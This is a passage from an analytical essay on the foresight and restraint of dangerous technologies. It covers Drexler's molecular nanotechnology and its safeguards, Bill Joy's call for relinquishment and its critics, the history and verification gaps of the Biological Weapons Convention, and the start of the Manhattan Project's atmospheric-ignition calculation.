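An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. If each machine copied itself every 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), one machine would become more than a billion billion within a week, as long as material and energy lasted. Copying would make the products cheap, but it would also make an accident dangerous. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". He was at least as worried about governments. The first state with assemblers could multiply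 its weapons in days and watch everyone with miniature devices. It would also no longer need its people as workers, and he feared a totalitarian state might then kill them.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, finds fears of runaway machines in every decade since the 1910s, but credits Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards at the molecular scale. Drexler suggested giving each machine a counter that limits how often it can copy itself, or making it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in laboratories. Researchers could use thumb-sized sealed laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone opened them. These measures would deal with accidents but would not stop someone else from building machines without them.

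### The options in "Strategies and Survival"

In "Strategies and Survival", chapter 12 of his book, Drexler asks whether people could avoid the danger by stopping the research. He quickly dismisses restraint by individual researchers because others would carry on the work.

Drexler took local suppression more seriously. He thought a political movement might well end the research in a city, a country or even an alliance, but only where the public has power over its government. If the movement fully succeeded, it would therefore hand the lead to a more repressive state. He thought one could argue for giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because a bomb cannot occupy territory or govern people. A state with advanced nanotechnology could do both, so a country that had given it up could not resist. He also feared that a campaign for suppression would turn activists against the researchers who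 shared their concerns.

He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but he saw two obstacles. First, there was no obvious place to draw the line. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, which distinguishes work on them from other activities, whereas biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits. Second, inspection would be difficult. Weapons plants are large, but a dangerous replicator would be microscopic, and nobody could be sure that no laboratory anywhere was close to a breakthrough. He judged such a ban almost impossible to negotiate or enforce.

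To suppress the research by force, one power would have to conquer and occupy nuclear-armed rivals, then restrain its own scientists and watch the whole world indefinitely. If it ever failed, the threat would emerge in a world that had developed no defences. In chapter 11, Drexler writes that only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent the technology indefinitely. He doubts that people would stay perfectly vigilant for ever, which is another form of the hazard-rate problem.

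Drexler then considers how to build the technology. He rejects an all-out secret programme by the democracies because Soviet intelligence would discover it and Soviet leaders might attack while they still could. He doubts a balance of power would last, because the machines multiply so fast that falling a day behind could be fatal. Joint development with the Soviet Union seems to him no harder than arms control, because either would require inspectors to work inside each other's laboratories. But joint development could leave both sides with equal and terrible weapons and a reason to strike first.

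The plan he accepts combines parts of these options. The cooperating democracies would keep a large enough lead to be careful. They would work through open institutions, invite Soviet participation, and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. They would use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that would find and destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He still sees a role for opposition to research, as "selective, intelligently targeted delay".

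The plan depends heavily on the leader being far ahead and trustworthy. Drexler wants the leading power to reassure its rivals, but in chapter 11 he expects it to use its military advantage, if necessary, to stop any opponent from catching up. A rival that read both chapters would have the same reason to attack early that Drexler thought a secret programme would give it.

In arguing against a worldwide ban, he also assumed that many groups would soon be close to building the technology. He expected it to spread across the world within ten to fifty years. Nobody has built it in the forty years since 1986, so a ban signed then would appear to have worked, even with poor inspections. His objections about small steps and hidden laboratories matter only once the technology is close to being built.

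### Exploratory engineering step by step

Drexler thought people could do little to slow technology down, so he wanted them to get better at foresight. His method, exploratory engineering, is to design systems that known physics allows but present tools cannot make. He explains it in an appendix to his book *Nanosystems* (1992), where he also calls it theoretical applied science. Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, describes it in a column for Nanotechnology Now as a bridge between science and engineering.

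The designer starts from physics that experiments have confirmed and relies on no future discovery. The designer then describes a device in enough detail to calculate how it would behave, even if nobody knows how to make it, and leaves wide safety margins. As Drexler points out, a bridge engineer who is unsure about the wind, traffic and steel can assume high winds, heavy traffic and weak steel, and still design a bridge that will stand.

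If the design works on these assumptions, the designer can claim a lower bound on what the technology could do, though a cleverer design might do better. An upper bound, like the claim that AGI is impossible, would have to cover every possible design. The method gives no dates, because a calculation about a finished machine does not show how long people will take to build it or whether anyone will pay for it. Drexler's forecast of ten to fifty years was therefore a separate judgement.

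One of the claims in *Nanosystems*, as Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, lists them, is that machines could position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Heat is an obvious threat to this, because it makes every part of a machine vibrate. If the tip of a mechanical arm behaves like a weight on a spring, physics gives the typical size σ of its vibration in one direction:

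σ² = kT / s

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, chosen for illustration, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. The tip would then be more than 0.1 nanometres out of place about once in a million tries. Doubling the stiffness reduces this to about once in 270 billion. At a million operations a second, the rate that *Nanosystems* claims for a single device, the first arm would miss about once a second and the stiffer one about once every three days.

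*Nanosystems* also claims that such machines could assemble a kilogram of material in under 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that placed a million atoms a second would place 10¹⁰ in that time, so the job would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. The arm Drexler designed contains about 4 million atoms. If those are mostly carbon, all the arms together would weigh less than half a gram, leaving nearly all the mass of a factory of a few kilograms for motors, cooling and supplies.

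These calculations show that heat and speed do not rule the machine out, but not that each reaction will work, that pure raw materials will reach the arms, or that the factory will survive its own waste heat. *Nanosystems* treats these problems in separate chapters. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) worked out a whole factory of many small fabricators, including its power needs and resistance to radiation damage, and concluded that it should be able to duplicate itself. But safety margins protect a design only against errors in the effects its designer considered, so an overlooked effect can still make it fail, however large the margins are.

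Supporters also credit this kind of theory with speeding up invention. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* points out that people understood the electrical relay in the 1820s and the idea of a stored program a few years later. They didn't build relay computers until much later, because nobody had a good theory of computation. If that is right, studying a dangerous technology in advance can bring it closer as well as prepare people for it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments worried about the same problem.

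### Does knowing the limits protect anyone?

Drexler hoped that such knowledge would let defenders begin designing shields before anyone had an assembler. It could also reduce surprise, since a government that knew how fast replicators might multiply would understand that a small technical lead could become a decisive military one. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects* describes strategists coming to this understanding in an imagined race between Japan, Europe and the United States, where they play nanotechnology war games and "come away shaken". Their alarm might lead them to cooperate or, just as easily, to spend more on the race.

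Attackers can use the same calculations. Drexler acknowledged that a state could design weapons in advance and build them as soon as it had assemblers. He also thought a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

Advance study can still help defenders under these conditions. Suppose a dangerous replicator takes one year to design and a shield takes ten. If both sides start when the first assembler appears, the world is exposed for nine years. If both start eight years earlier, the attacker is ready when the assembler appears, and the world is exposed for only two years until the shield is ready. The side with more design work gains more from an early start. But if only the attackers study in advance, the exposure lasts ten years, a year longer than if neither side had done so. Publishing the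 calculations is therefore safer when someone is funding work on defence.

Some danger would remain even then, because Drexler expected that engineers would need assemblers to build shields, and dangerous replicators would be possible by then. He admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields accurately. He based his confidence on analogies with immune systems and police forces, which often succeed, and on the advantages defenders have in prepared positions and local knowledge. Immune systems also fail often, as he conceded, and a single failure against a dangerous replicator could make recovery impossible.

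Advance study can also expose false alarms, as the case of gray goo suggests. While working on *Nanosystems*, Drexler concluded that tiny self-copying machines were needlessly complex and inefficient, and that a desktop factory with its machinery fixed in place would be simpler. Manufacturers would then have no reason to build the self-copying machines people feared. Freitas later calculated, as Rintamaki recounts, that runaway replicators would give off enough heat for people to detect them easily. Someone could still build a replicator on purpose, but both results make an accident much less likely.

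Public alarm nevertheless grew, and it peaked after the computer scientist Bill Joy called in 2000 for people to give up research on self-replicating technologies, eight years after *Nanosystems* appeared. Drexler had partly foreseen the problem in 1986, when he complained that experts settled technical disputes by fighting in the press. He proposed a "fact forum", though nobody set one up for nanotechnology. Each side would list what it saw as the key facts, and a referee would look for statements both could accept. A technical panel acceptable to both sides would then write opinions on the rest, without recommending policy.

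### Smalley, Jones and the official reviews

The dispute instead took place in magazines. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. In Rintamaki's summary, Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would need about ten atoms around the reaction site to control it, and there is no room for them. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would stick to the manipulator and not come off.

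Drexler replied that his machines would bring one reactive molecule to one site, rather than hold every atom with a separate finger. A tip needs only about three atoms at that site. Experimenters had already moved and released single atoms. In 2003, a Japanese group used an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very sharp tip, to remove and replace individual silicon atoms at about −195 °C.

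When the two men debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* that year, Smalley shifted to an argument from chemistry. He accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise work, but said they need water, which limits what they can make. Drexler answered that his factories would not use enzymes or water. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won. The experiments do refute the claim that a tip can never pick up an atom and put it down. But Smalley had denied that an assembler could work at all, and moving silicon atoms on a cold surface is a long way from building a diamond gear. Drexler could not point to an experiment that had built anything like one.

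The physicist Richard Jones made a more practical criticism in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). In the warm, wet conditions inside cells, molecules constantly jostle each other, surfaces stick together and parts bend. Cells exploit these conditions, and Jones expected engineers to get further by imitating cells than by shrinking gears and bearings. He also asked whether tiny diamond parts would keep the surfaces their designers gave them, and how a factory could take in raw materials without letting in stray molecules. Rintamaki replies that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with vibration, mechanosynthesis and error correction. The reply is fair on vibration, since the arithmetic above shows that a stiff enough arm can control it. Calculation is less likely to settle Jones's questions about surfaces and contamination, which concern whether anyone can make and run such an arm.

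Official reviewers endorsed neither side. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and focused on the safety of nanoparticles. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council, which Congress had asked to review the government's nanotechnology programme, reported on the calculations in *Nanosystems*. According to Drexler, it wrote that error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and it called for experiments to connect the models with reality. Drexler welcomed this as the first competent judgement in twenty years. The committee was kinder than Smalley, but it lacked the confidence in the calculations that a lower bound is supposed to provide.

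Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the risks, found little agreement on whether the technology is feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler stressed the difference between what he described in *Engines of Creation* and what he described in *Nanosystems*. By then, almost thirty years of advance study had shown that several supposed physical barriers were not barriers. But it had not established how soon a foundation or a government should worry, which is what they most needed to know and a question exploratory engineering does not try to answer.

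### Why nobody has built it

As of 2026, a factory of this kind still exists only as a design. Rintamaki, who supports Drexler's programme and planned experiments of his own, divides the work of building one into five stages: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. When he wrote in 2024, experimenters had clearly reached only the first. IBM researchers had arranged 35 xenon atoms into their company's logo in 1990, and another group had made a rewritable memory out of single atoms by 2016. A theoretical study in 2008 proposed a set of tools for building diamond by mechanosynthesis, but Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up.

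The biological route has gone much better. By 2006, Drexler could cite million-atom DNA structures that researchers had designed and made in a single day. In 2024, David Baker received a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins. His work achieves the first step of the 1981 proposal. However, Open Philanthropy does not count folded DNA or atom-moving microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because people cannot program either to make large objects.

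Drexler and his supporters partly blame a lack of money. The United States launched a multi-billion-dollar nanotechnology initiative in 2001, and Drexler says its organisers spent nothing on molecular manufacturing and invited no one to speak about it. They worked on coatings and particles, could not deliver what the public had come to expect, and did not want to be associated with gray goo. Rintamaki adds that Drexler's 2007 roadmap went unfunded, and thinks the loss of scientific momentum did more harm than the loss of money. As with solar geoengineering, weak evidence and a lack of experiments reinforced each other.

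But Drexler himself describes the taboo as mainly American, and European and Asian governments had their own nanotechnology programmes. A British research council paid the physicist Philip Moriarty to test mechanosynthesis with atomic force microscopes. None of this work produced a three-dimensional machine. The tools are also very slow. At one atom a minute, a single microscope would need more than seven years of faultless work to place the 4 million atoms in one of the robotic arms Drexler designed. More money would probably have brought more progress, but difficulty seems to be the main reason the technology does not exist.

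Restraint explains very little of why molecular nanotechnology has not been built. Most of those who declined to fund it thought it was impossible or too far off to be worth the money, so it fails the AI Impacts test for a resisted temptation. Fear played some part, because the gray goo stories made the subject embarrassing, but embarrassment would do little to stop a government that believed it could gain a decisive weapon. Molecular nanotechnology therefore does not belong on a list of successful bans, and we can learn little from it about whether a ban could work.

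The absence of molecular nanotechnology so far counts against the early forecasts. Someone who in 1986 saw a 90% chance of success within fifty years, with the same yearly chance until it succeeded, should have put the chance of no success by 2026 at 16%. The absence is weaker evidence that the technology will never come. Engineers can test many of its parts separately, so it does not clearly face the kind of barrier that Bostrom thought might stop progress for good. The yearly chance of success may also rise, since Drexler expected automated engineering to speed up the development of assemblers.

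## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, tested by the ban on biological weapons

Drexler thought nobody could stop molecular nanotechnology, so he wanted people to prepare for it. Bill Joy read Drexler's book and reached the opposite conclusion. Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and the main designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. His *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) called for giving up technologies that are too dangerous, including some of the knowledge behind them.

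Joy had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy began to expect assemblers within twenty years, and personal computers a million times as powerful by 2030. That October he gave a short talk, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). It asked only for a discussion of what humanity wants to become, but by the following April he wanted some of the research to stop.

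### Joy's argument step by step

The essay covers genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which Joy groups together as GNR. His argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. GNR will let people make things that copy themselves, so a single release could spread widely and nobody could call it back.
2. Individuals and small groups will be able to use GNR, because they will need knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants.
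3. Sooner or later one of them will cause a catastrophe, by malice or by accident.
4. Defences will not keep up, and building them would create new dangers.
5. Human survival matters more than the benefits people would lose.
6. People are able to limit these technologies enough to remove much of the danger.
7. Therefore people should limit them, even if that means giving up some knowledge.

Joy spends far more of the essay on copying, access and defence than on whether anyone could enforce the limits. He writes that a bomb explodes only once, but a virus or a self-copying machine can keep multiplying after its maker loses control of it. Companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit and had nothing to gain by publicising the dangers.

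The number of people with access can matter more than how dangerous any one of them is. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy said that only the American and Soviet governments had held unlimited power in the nuclear age. He thought society might barely cope with many companies having dangerous technology in their laboratories, but not with every person in the world having it. If two governments each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. If a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, it is about 63%.

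Joy doubted defences for similar reasons. He told Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that attackers have the advantage because a defence has to be perfect. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has a 37% chance of stopping a hundred in a row, and one plague could be enough. Joy also feared that Drexler's active shields might malfunction, like an immune system attacking its own body, and destroy the living world.

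Joy also considered escape into space, but it would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. That left relinquishment, which he called the only realistic alternative. But ruling out shields and escape does not show that relinquishment is realistic, since all three might fail. Joy needed evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology and keep to the decision, and he relied mainly on the ban on biological weapons.

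### What Joy would have given up, and how he would have checked

Joy never listed exactly what people should give up. He named three entire fields, yet he thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably good if developed with care. His main concern about genetic engineering was that somebody could use it to make a plague. In the Salon interview he said society would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools. He suggested unpublished patents, but admitted he did not know how to enforce them. The Harvard Crimson reported that he stopped short of proposing a body to oversee technology.

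Joy's later proposals were more specific. Heron, in *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research*, reports that Joy wanted to make businesses insure against catastrophes if their peers judged their research risky, and to give guilds of scientists the authority to keep some dangerous information secret. A passage that Christine reproduces in *Bill Joy suggests insurance as risk reduction mechanism for nanotechnology* explains how insurance could replace regulation by making dangerous products expensive, so that companies would withdraw the most expensive ones.

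Joy's own essay gives a reason to doubt this in a note citing David Forrest's argument that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. Insurance can make a company more careful about accidents that an insurer could pay for, but no insurer could pay for extinction, and terrorists would not buy insurance. Joy was not satisfied with his remedies either. He told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that he had written a book of prescriptions and was holding it back for that reason.

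The essay is more definite about verification, the means of checking that others comply. Joy wanted a system similar to the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks in computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new protection for their intellectual property in return for openness. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if it harmed them personally. He recognised that verification is harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that people would resist the loss of privacy. But the ban on biological weapons was a poor model, because in 2000 it had no inspection system, only a negotiation in Geneva to create one.

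### Broad and narrow relinquishment

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy in 1998, agreed with him about the dangers. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that they disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment, or how much of a technology people should give up. Broad relinquishment abandons a whole field, such as nanotechnology, while narrow relinquishment gives up only particular capabilities within it.

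Kurzweil thought broad relinquishment was neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it came from a general trend towards smaller devices that many unconnected projects were pursuing. He quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had written that people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, since medicine depends on all the other sciences. Kurzweil thought abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people as the only ones with the expertise. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop such progress.

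Joy's best answer about underground research is that it would be slower. By his account, commercial money was driving genetics, nanotechnology and robotics forward, and most of that money would not fund secret work. A secret group also cannot recruit openly or compare results with other laboratories. This answer is convincing for terrorists and small companies, but much less so for a government, which can hide a well-funded programme inside its army.

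Joy, too, feared a police state. He told Reiss that centralised strategies do not work, that scientists should police themselves, and that people may have to give up some powerful technology to keep their civil liberties. If anyone with a computer could make a plague, a frightened government would have a reason to watch everybody, so surveillance might come even without relinquishment. But self-policing does not restrain people who reject it, and Joy worried most about those people. To find them, inspectors would need much of the surveillance he hoped to avoid.

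In *Responses to Joy in Wired*, the novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that relinquishing a technology is probably a bad idea if enforcing the ban requires someone to keep the technology. If inspectors needed assemblers to find secret ones, for example, someone would have to keep the banned machines.

Kurzweil's proposals were narrow. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also suggested banning self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture" would instead require each machine to get its instructions from a secure central server, so the server's operators could stop the copying by withholding them.

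Like Drexler's safeguards, these rules would help only against accidents. Kurzweil relied partly on defences against attackers, and he took comfort from the limited damage done by computer viruses, which he estimated at much less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. Joy could reply that defenders of computers often learn from successful attacks and then repair the machines, but nobody can revive people killed by a plague. Kurzweil expected a far more intense response to a lethal threat, but a response that begins after the first attack may come too late.

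Joy and Kurzweil later agreed on one case. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* mentions an article they wrote together for the *New York Times* in October 2005. They condemned the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus because they thought somebody could use it to make a weapon. Joy was asking to restrict knowledge, as he had in 2000, and Kurzweil could accept the restriction because it applied to only one genome within virology.

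### Would restraint disarm the responsible?

The philosopher Max More called relinquishment unworkable and unethical in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered cures, wealth and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would obey it and leave the technology to people driven by hatred and ambition. He argued that open societies should instead develop these technologies faster and learn to defend themselves.

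Joy's best answer is that having a dangerous technology does not always protect a country from it. A government that makes a plague does not become immune to other plagues. Vaccines, detectors and hospitals protect it, and it can develop all of these without a stock of weapons. More's argument is stronger where defenders need the same tool as attackers, as they would if only assemblers could build Drexler's shields.

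More's ethical objection was about the people new technology could save. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction" of humanity and thought that holding back the research would make people complicit in it. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. A similar argument for relinquishment works only if relinquishment requires little sacrifice and has a real chance of succeeding, and More denied both.

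The expected benefit of relinquishment depends heavily on its chance of success. Joy cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30%. With six billion people alive, a 30% risk means 1.8 billion expected deaths. If relinquishment had a 10% chance of removing that risk, it would save 180 million lives on average. If it had one chance in ten thousand, it would save 180,000, and delaying a single important cure could lead to more deaths than that. Counting future generations would strengthen Joy's case, unless a failed ban made extinction more likely, as More believed it would.

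Joy told Reiss that clean water would reduce disease more than high-tech medicine would. That may be true of many diseases of poverty, but clean water does not help somebody with Parkinson's disease. Joy's answer on cures is stronger if he asks only for narrow relinquishment, which would leave most medical research alone. More also accepted that people might voluntarily give up inherently dangerous methods where a safer route exists.

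### Institutions as brakes

In *Don't Count Society Out*, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (2001) accuse Joy of tunnel vision. They argue that he projected each technology forward by itself and ignored how existing laws, markets, protests and professional habits would slow it or change its course. As an example of such tunnel vision, they recall a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat and light people's homes.

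Brown and Duguid's best example is genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, protesters, regulators and wary customers had forced companies to retreat. The firm behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it and then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid argue that delay and caution can be useful when speed is part of the problem.

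They also point out that nothing copies itself without a suitable environment. Early self-copying machines would be fragile and depend on conditions that people control. A virus that kills too efficiently runs out of hosts, and people can fight it with quarantine and public health rules.

Joy could answer that institutions slowed modified food because the companies needed customers and permits, whereas a terrorist needs neither. He told Walker that society lacked the mechanisms to make such decisions and that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture. That number is a guess, but Brown and Duguid themselves called for radically new institutions. Their point about hosts is only partly reassuring, because a virus could kill a large part of humanity before it ran out of people to infect.

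They were right that Joy's dates for nanotechnology were too early. He had relied too heavily on present progress, but they made a similar mistake about machines by relying too heavily on present difficulties. In 2001 they judged that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language, but language models now converse fluently.

### Why the United States gave up its biological weapons

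Joy called the American renunciation of biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". By his account, the United States gave them up unilaterally and without preconditions because it realised that they take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so its own research could end up arming hostile states and terrorists.

The American programme had begun in 1943 and had its main laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. By 1973 the military had destroyed its stocks.

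Joy is right about one of Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom Joy cites, had warned the government that it was pioneering a cheap weapon for others to copy. But Nixon had other reasons too. Many officers considered germs slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States could already deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Nixon also wanted credit for arms control while Americans were protesting the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Giving up weapons his armed forces hardly wanted was much easier than persuading companies to abandon profitable work.

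Nixon's decision was also narrower than anything Joy's essay seems to ask for. He gave up weapons, but the government still pursued almost all of the knowledge behind them. American biologists went on studying dangerous microbes, and within a few years they could move genes from one species to another. The precedent therefore supports Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment better than it supports giving up fields of research.

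### The convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. They may keep microbes and toxins only in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of these weapons in war. The convention has no end date, so it is meant to prevent the weapons indefinitely, although several countries had built them before it existed.

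The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Inspection would have been difficult anyway, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a country that destroys its stock can grow another from a small sample. The convention's wording adds to the difficulty by making the legality of work depend on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see.

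The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, while the army ran its own laboratories. Soviet scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. Historians agree that the programme was the largest biological weapons programme ever.

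In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, and the true number may be higher because the KGB seized hospital records. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and many Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible for years. But two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. His team estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

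American officials had accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1980 but could not prove it. The decisive evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end. He also admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the Communist Party's leader in the region.

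These events partly support Joy's idea that scientists should report violations, since insiders revealed what satellite surveillance and diplomacy had not. But the first of them came forward about fifteen years after the Soviet Union began breaking the convention, and had to flee the country to do so. Any scheme that relies on insiders is likely to face long delays in states that punish them.

The case also bears out More's prediction that the less scrupulous side would carry on alone. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying when they said they had given up biological weapons. Inspections might have weakened that suspicion. Still, the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against the United States, which kept its nuclear weapons throughout. A country can safely give up one weapon when it can still deter an attack with another. But if Drexler was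 right that an opponent could use nanotechnology to overwhelm every other weapon, those weapons would not protect a country that gave nanotechnology up.

### Attempts to add inspections

In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US State Department has said in recent annual reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, though Russia denies having one.

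Members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare certain sites and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Joy had expected commercial secrecy to be an obstacle in his essay a year earlier, but neither he nor the negotiators had found a way around it.

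Since then members have relied mainly on annual declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, but many members do not submit them. The convention's support office employs only a handful of people. In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukraine. The United States denied this, and the Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation.

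Later that year the members set up a working group to consider verification and other ways to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Software might help find suspicious purchases or publications, but inspectors would still have to get into closed military laboratories, and as of 2026 the convention still has no inspectorate.

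### What the ban stopped

The ban has had successes. The United States dismantled a large and capable programme, and nearly every country has joined the convention. No government now claims a right to biological weapons, and none is known to have used them on a large scale in war since 1975. The convention is not the only reason for this, because Britain had dropped its offensive programme in the 1950s and few armies had used such weapons before. But it made giving up these weapons a legal duty rather than a choice that governments could reverse, and it forced violators to work in secret.

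The ban failed to stop the Soviet programme, which ended only as the Soviet state collapsed. South Africa ran a smaller programme in the 1980s although it had joined the convention. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, made anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons. UN inspectors exposed the Iraqi programme after the 1991 Gulf War, but they had far greater powers than the convention provides, and Iraq still withheld the truth until 1995.

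Even a ban that several states break can reduce the danger. Suppose twenty states would have biological weapons without a ban but only three would with one, and each armed state has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. The ban then cuts the yearly chance of at least one accident from about 18% to 3%. Over fifty years, however, the three states still have a 78% chance of at least one accident. The ban is clearly worth having if the harm from each accident is limited, as it was at Sverdlovsk, but it is not nearly enough if a single accident could end civilisation, as Joy feared.

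Joy worried more about individuals and small groups than about states, and their record is mixed. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but made nobody seriously ill because it used a harmless vaccine strain. The failure counts against Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough, at least with the tools of the time. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at Fort Detrick had sent them, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skills and material from defensive research, which the convention allows.

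## The first atomic bomb and the quantum computer: limits calculated before building

Drexler's calculations about molecular machines settled little, because official reviewers did not trust the theory enough to act on it and nobody ran the experiments that could have tested it. In two other cases the theory was strong enough to act on. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb calculated that it could not set the air on fire. Fifty years later, mathematicians worked out which codes a quantum computer would break, long before anyone could build one large enough to do so.

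### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei release energy by fusing, but they repel each other and seldom fuse except at enormous temperatures. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalls that in 1942 Edward Teller asked about eight physicists at Berkeley what a bomb would do to the nitrogen in the air. If the heat made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make others fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

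Such a fire could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost heat. Let G(T) be the energy that fusion adds each second to a small quantity of air at temperature T, and L(T) the energy that the same air loses as radiation. The fire needs a temperature at which

G(T) > L(T)

The loss is large because fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Stars, by contrast, keep burning because their radiation escapes very slowly.

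Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain the method in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that any two nuclei that hit each other hard enough would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that any likely outcome could supply. If the energy loss exceeded even this inflated gain, it would also exceed the real gain.

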